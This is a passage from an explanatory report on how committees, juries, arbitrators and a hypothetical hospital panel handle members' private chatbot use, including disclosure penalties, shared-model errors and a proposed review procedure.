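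Many people ignore bans on AI use. More than a fifth of the ICML reviewers under a ban admitted to using AI anyway. A ban also gives people who break it a reason to keep quiet. New Mexico tells jurors to report any news accounts they come across and anyone who discusses the case in their presence, but it doesn't tell them to report a fellow juror who has used a chatbot. If two jurors asked ChatGPT at home and said nothing, the other ten would have no way of noticing.

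Judges have more freedom than jurors to use AI. Any California court that did not completely ban generative AI for its judges and staff had to adopt a written policy on its use by December 15, 2025, according to the law firm Walsworth (2025).

### Recording a judgment first

Another rule lets members use AI but requires each to write down an opinion first. Anna, Ben and Carla would write down 40, 50 and 30 before any chatbot could influence them. If Anna later argued for 56, she would at least know that her opinion had changed. Similarly, the German screening software shows its alert only after the radiologist's first reading.

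Having members write down separate estimates before they talk is better supported by evidence than most of these rules. In the experiments on pairs, students who did this were more accurate than those who started talking at once, and no less open to outside advice. But the experiments didn't involve AI or groups of three, and people in hidden-profile tasks judge new facts in light of the view they already hold. It is probably safer for members to give their first estimates to the chair than to announce them.

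A record of members' estimates can suggest that two of them share a source. Suppose everyone writes a second estimate on arriving at the hearing. If Anna has gone from 40 to 56 and Carla from 30 to 50, while Ben has stayed at 50, the chair has a reason to ask what Anna and Carla read, though they may just have studied the file more carefully. Anna's first estimate doesn't show her independent judgment if she opened the chatbot before writing it, so the hospital would do better to collect first estimates in the room where members first see the file.

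The European Union's AI Act requires separate judgments for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches a face on camera to a database. Under Article 14, an organization may not act on a match unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with suitable training and authority. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, so many of the most important systems could be exempt.

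It does not apply yet. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for this group of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives December 2, 2027, as the date they start to apply.

The two people in Article 14(5) work separately, but both start from the system's match. *Recital 73*, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, says that one of them may be the person operating the system, and that it could be enough for the system's logs to record both verifications. Such a log shows that two people confirmed the match, but it need not show whether they compared the faces themselves or both gave the pictures to the same chatbot. If each verifier would catch 80 percent of false matches and their errors were independent, together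 they would miss 4 percent. If both instead relied on one chatbot that also caught 80 percent, they would miss 20 percent.

### Telling the other members

The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb) has one of the few official rules that directly address private advice. Its *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration (2025)* states that an arbitrator "should consult with the other arbitrators" on the same tribunal about using any AI tool in the case. If two arbitrators said they were using ChatGPT, the third would know that they might share an error. But the guideline doesn't specify when arbitrators should consult each other or in how much detail, so the third might not learn that the other two had asked the same question.

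Ciarb is more specific about what arbitrators owe the parties. It encourages arbitrators to let the parties comment on any AI tool, and says they should not use it if the parties disagree about it. An appended model agreement requires disclosure "in advance of the relevant use". Under an optional order for high-risk uses, the parties have 14 days to object in writing and can ask for a hearing. The tribunal then has another 14 days to decide, so an arbitrator could wait about a month before using a tool.

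Other institutions tell the parties less. HSJ Chronicle's *California Judges Test AI Court Assistant Without Telling Litigants* reports that two of the state's largest trial courts are testing software that can help draft orders and write research memos.

The best evidence for telling colleagues about AI advice comes from the mammogram experiment, in which radiologists corrected an AI's mistakes more often when they knew the source. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, a colleague who knows whether Anna consulted the chatbot can also offset its influence completely. However, it is hard to get Anna to tell her colleagues.

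### Why silence pays

People who disclose that they used AI tend to be trusted less. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found this effect whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and even when people already knew about the AI use. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, summarizes the 13 experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16 percent when they learned the professor had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20 percent. Saying that the AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed its output didn't help. Trust fell further when someone else revealed the AI use than when the user disclosed it.

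In a follow-up paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann trace the loss of trust to three impressions of the person who discloses using AI: that they are not working in the normal way, are less committed to the job, and are presenting work that is not really their own. Ben could form all three impressions of Anna if she mentioned her chatbot.

Disclosure is meant to reduce trust somewhat. Ben should be more cautious about a complication rate if it came from a chatbot and nobody has checked it, but he should not also dismiss what Anna found in the file herself. Her fear that he will may be enough to stop her from disclosing that she used the chatbot.

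Suppose disclosure would cost Anna an amount D in her colleagues' trust, exposure would cost her a larger amount E, and the chance of exposure is q. If trust is all she cares about, silence is the better bet when

q × E < D

If her colleagues have a one-in-ten chance of finding out that she used a chatbot, she is better off telling them only if being exposed would hurt her more than ten times as much as confessing. The real chance may be lower, because a chat on her own phone at home is hard to discover. She could also lose influence by telling them, as in the averaging example, where her share of the panel's judgment fell once Ben and Carla learned about the chatbot. Schilke and Reimann warn that the penalty for disclosing AI use can encourage concealment and fall selectively on people who follow the rules. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) cites research in which many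 workers hid their AI use because they worried about how others would judge them.

A member who truthfully denies using AI may be punished too. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) had people count emojis in a grid for a bonus of £1, and some of these people had an AI's help. Another 491 people could then spend up to 40 pence of their own money to destroy that bonus, and each penny spent destroyed five pence. They destroyed 36 percent of the earnings of people who had used the AI on every task. They also destroyed more of the earnings of people who said they hadn't used it than of people whose non-use they could see. So if the chair asked everyone whether they had used AI and Carla honestly said no, Ben might not believe her.

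Honesty did soften the reaction to heavy users, who lost less when they reported their own use than when others could observe it. The experiment may exaggerate the hostility, though, because it rewarded effort on a tedious task and the punishers gained nothing from right answers. Ben, by contrast, benefits if Anna's chatbot helps the panel decide correctly.

### Where the penalty disappears

The penalty for disclosing AI use may depend on how common AI use is. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied whether the attached note said the author had used AI and whether it described the author as a beginner or a principal engineer. Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on how competent the author seemed, but the job title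 did have an effect, even though the code was identical.

Of these engineers, 97.8 percent used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Gai and colleagues at a Chinese technology company, in which engineers who had not adopted AI rated its users as clearly less competent, while those who had adopted it showed almost no bias. This doesn't fit easily with the 13 experiments, where even frequent AI users trusted people less after a disclosure, though those experiments asked about trust rather than competence. Some of the Microsoft engineers may also have missed the label. Of their 238 written comments on code labeled as AI-assisted, 28 mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest.

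The amount of detail may also matter. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news readers, found that only some AI disclosures create this dilemma. No participant in these experiments had to reach a joint decision with the person who disclosed.

A group could try to spread the penalty by announcing that "a member" had used AI. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) models this for economics papers with several authors. Readers who aren't told which author used the tool assign each of n authors a 1/n chance, so on a panel of three each member would carry a third of the suspicion. This would reduce the suspicion on Anna but increase it on Ben and Carla, who still wouldn't know which of her points to check. The data give little sign that authors are more willing to disclose AI use when they share the penalty, since single authors disclosed it more often than teams of any size.

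### Showing the question and the answer

Anna could tell her colleagues that she used a chatbot but not show them the conversation. If she does show it, Carla can test the chatbot by asking about another surgeon, much as the majority in *Ross* tested it by asking about a used car. In Stockholm, the radiologists who discussed doubtful mammograms could see the AI's score and markings.

Requiring members to show each other their AI exchanges reveals more than the other rules do, if members comply. If Anna's and Carla's printouts show the same complication rate, Ben can see that he has one source, not two. Ciarb's model agreement lets a tribunal ask the parties for their prompts so that it can try to reproduce an AI's answer. It requires arbitrators to disclose that they use AI, but has no matching clause about their prompts.

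A printout can still mislead if Anna chooses which conversation to print. Suppose the chatbot would call the surgeon safe 30 percent of the time. If she asked in five separate chats, she would have an 83 percent chance of getting at least one such answer (1 − 0.7⁵). The rule therefore has to cover every conversation about the case, including the ones that didn't support her view.

The main drawback of disclosing private advice to the group is that it can then have too much influence on everyone. The fifteen-person committees in Edinburgh followed a visible expert every time, to their own disadvantage. Disclosure also doesn't make a claim easy to check, as the teams with the partly informed chatbot Alex found. A member who pastes a surgeon's record into a commercial chatbot may break confidentiality before the panel has met, a risk that Ciarb also raises for arbitrators.

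### One chatbot for everyone, or for one member

An institution can remove Anna's advantage by giving all members the same tool. The judiciary of England and Wales now has Copilot Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, on all judicial devices, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issues refreshed guidance on use of AI*. If an institution supplies nothing, the advantage may go to whoever pays for the best model. Reimann has warned of such a gap, since some subscriptions cost up to $200 a month.

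Giving every member access to the chatbot removes one member's privilege, but it also exposes them all to the same errors. If only Anna has the chatbot, Ben and Carla keep their own view of the case, but she may gain influence over them. The table uses the averaging model to show where the panel's final judgment comes from if anyone who privately reads the chatbot's answer moves 40 percent of the way toward it.

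| Who reads the answer | Anna's first view | Ben's | Carla's | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Anna, and all have equal influence | 20% | 33% | 33% | 13% |
| Only Anna, and the others partly defer to her | 43% | 14% | 14% | 29% |
| All three, at home | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| All three, after agreeing on an estimate | 27% | 27% | 27% | 20% |

In the second row, Anna and her chatbot account for more than 70 percent of the judgment. In the third, the members have equal influence, but the chatbot has twice as much as any of them. Which is worse depends on how often the chatbot is right, which a hospital may not know.

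The last row suggests that timing can ease the conflict. If the panel reads the answer together after reaching its own estimate, members stay equal and the chatbot has half as much influence as when they all read it at home. This row is an extrapolation from results on pairs to a group of three. The drawback is that members can't use AI to prepare and will make less use of the chatbot when it is right.

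Another possibility, which no experiment has tried, is to give the chatbot to two members and leave out a different one each time. Nobody would always have the advantage, and every case would have one reader whom the chatbot had not influenced. The other two could outvote that reader, so the unadvised member would need the right to demand a recheck. In German screening, a single suspicious reader can already send a case to conference but cannot order a recall. If Ben is the one left out and is right 60 percent of the time, he would call for a recheck in 60 percent of the cases where the chatbot had misled both colleagues.

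### Different models for different members

If Anna and Carla both want advice, they could use models from different companies. This helps only as far as the models make different mistakes. Suppose each model judges 80 percent of surgeons correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong 4 percent of the time. But pairs of leading models can disagree on as few as 16 percent of multiple-choice questions. If Anna's and Carla's models disagreed that rarely about surgeons, both would be wrong 12 percent of the time. That is lower than the 20 percent for one shared model, but three times the rate for models with independent errors.

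Assigning different models to different members has drawbacks. One model may be better than the other, which gives its users an advantage that equal access would remove. Members may also overestimate what agreement between two brands proves. If Carla also asked Anna's model at home, the assignment wouldn't reveal that both had relied on it. None of the official rules discussed here assigns models this way.

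### Limiting what members may ask

An institution can control what people use AI for instead of who uses it. Ciarb says tribunals should avoid handing AI tasks such as "legal analysis, research and interpretation of facts and law" if this could influence a decision. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) covers judges in England and Wales. *AI and the Judiciary*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, says the guidance accepts AI for summarizing long texts and for administration but warns against using it for legal research or analysis.

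ICML's trial offers some support for such limits, since allowing limited AI use barely changed its decisions. But many reviewers broke the limit, so its effect is unclear.

Helping is also harder to separate from judging than the rules imply. If Anna asks for a summary of the surgeon's file and the chatbot leaves out the new anesthetist, it has influenced the decision without offering an opinion. In the charity experiment, groups with an AI that only summarized the discussion divided their money differently from groups without one. Ciarb warns that arbitrators must consider all the arguments and exhibits, not just a selection made by an AI.

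A limit on questions doesn't reveal when members rely on the same chatbot. Anna and Carla could both follow the rules, ask the same chatbot for a summary and miss the same fact. Making each of them accountable doesn't help either. When the October 2025 guidance came out, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) stressed judges' personal responsibility "for all material produced in their name", but two judges can each take full responsibility for the same chatbot's mistake.

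### A chair who asks

A member who doesn't mention using AI may not be trying to hide it. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) describes a study by Hwang and colleagues in which workers didn't volunteer their AI use because they assumed clients could spot it, even though the clients wanted to know. The chair can address this misunderstanding by asking every member whether they used AI. Members then don't have to decide whether to raise the subject, and no one stands out by answering.

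The wording of the question probably matters. "Did you use AI?" encourages people to deny it, and the emoji experiment suggests that colleagues may distrust an honest denial. The chair could instead ask where each main claim came from. Anna would then have to say that the complication rate came from a chatbot, and so would Carla. Ben would learn that two of the arguments he had heard should count as one. The experiment on overlapping signals suggests that people can make that correction when the overlap is simple.

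No experiment seems to have tested what happens when a chair asks members about their chatbot use. Ciarb's guideline comes closest to requiring the question, although it puts the duty on each arbitrator rather than on the presiding one. Asking takes a few minutes and uses up some goodwill. It doesn't work if members lie, and someone else has to ask if the chair has used a chatbot, as many of ICML's area chairs had.

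### A procedure for the hospital panel

The hospital could combine several of these rules. It could let members use AI at home, since it can hardly stop them, and design the rest of the process to give the group several chances to catch an error.

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| 1. Members read the file at the hospital. Before leaving, each gives the chair a private estimate with reasons. | Direct test in pairs of people, without AI |
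| 2. Members may use an approved chatbot at home, and save every conversation about the case. | Inference |
| 3. On arrival, each writes a second estimate. | Inference |
| 4. Each member says what they noticed in the file before anyone mentions a chatbot's answer. | Inference from hidden-profile experiments |
| 5. The chair asks where each important claim came from, and members show the conversations behind it. | Direct test that knowing a reading came from AI helps radiologists correct it; inference for the question itself |
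| 6. Somebody checks the claims that matter most against the surgeon's record. Any member can insist on this. | Inference from the experiment with Alex and from *Ross* |
| 7. Members vote privately, and the chair compares the votes with both sets of estimates. | Inference from the formal models |

No experiment has tested the whole sequence, and the steps could interfere with each other. Members who know they will have to show their conversations may ask more careful questions or switch to a chatbot the hospital hasn't approved.

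Suppose Anna and Carla both ask the same chatbot, and it counts the surgeon's emergency operations as routine ones. Anna's estimate rises from 40 to 56 and Carla's from 30 to 50. At step 5 they show their conversations, and Ben notices the same complication rate in both. He checks the record, counts the emergency operations, and the panel starts again with the right figure. If neither woman says she asked a chatbot, the chair can still see that two estimates rose by 16 and 20 points overnight, which is a reason to check the complication rate more closely.

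If both had asked the chatbot before writing their first estimates and then kept quiet about it, the estimates would look normal and the chair would get no useful answer to the question. Ben could still catch the mistake in step 6, because he can count the operations himself without knowing where a number came from.
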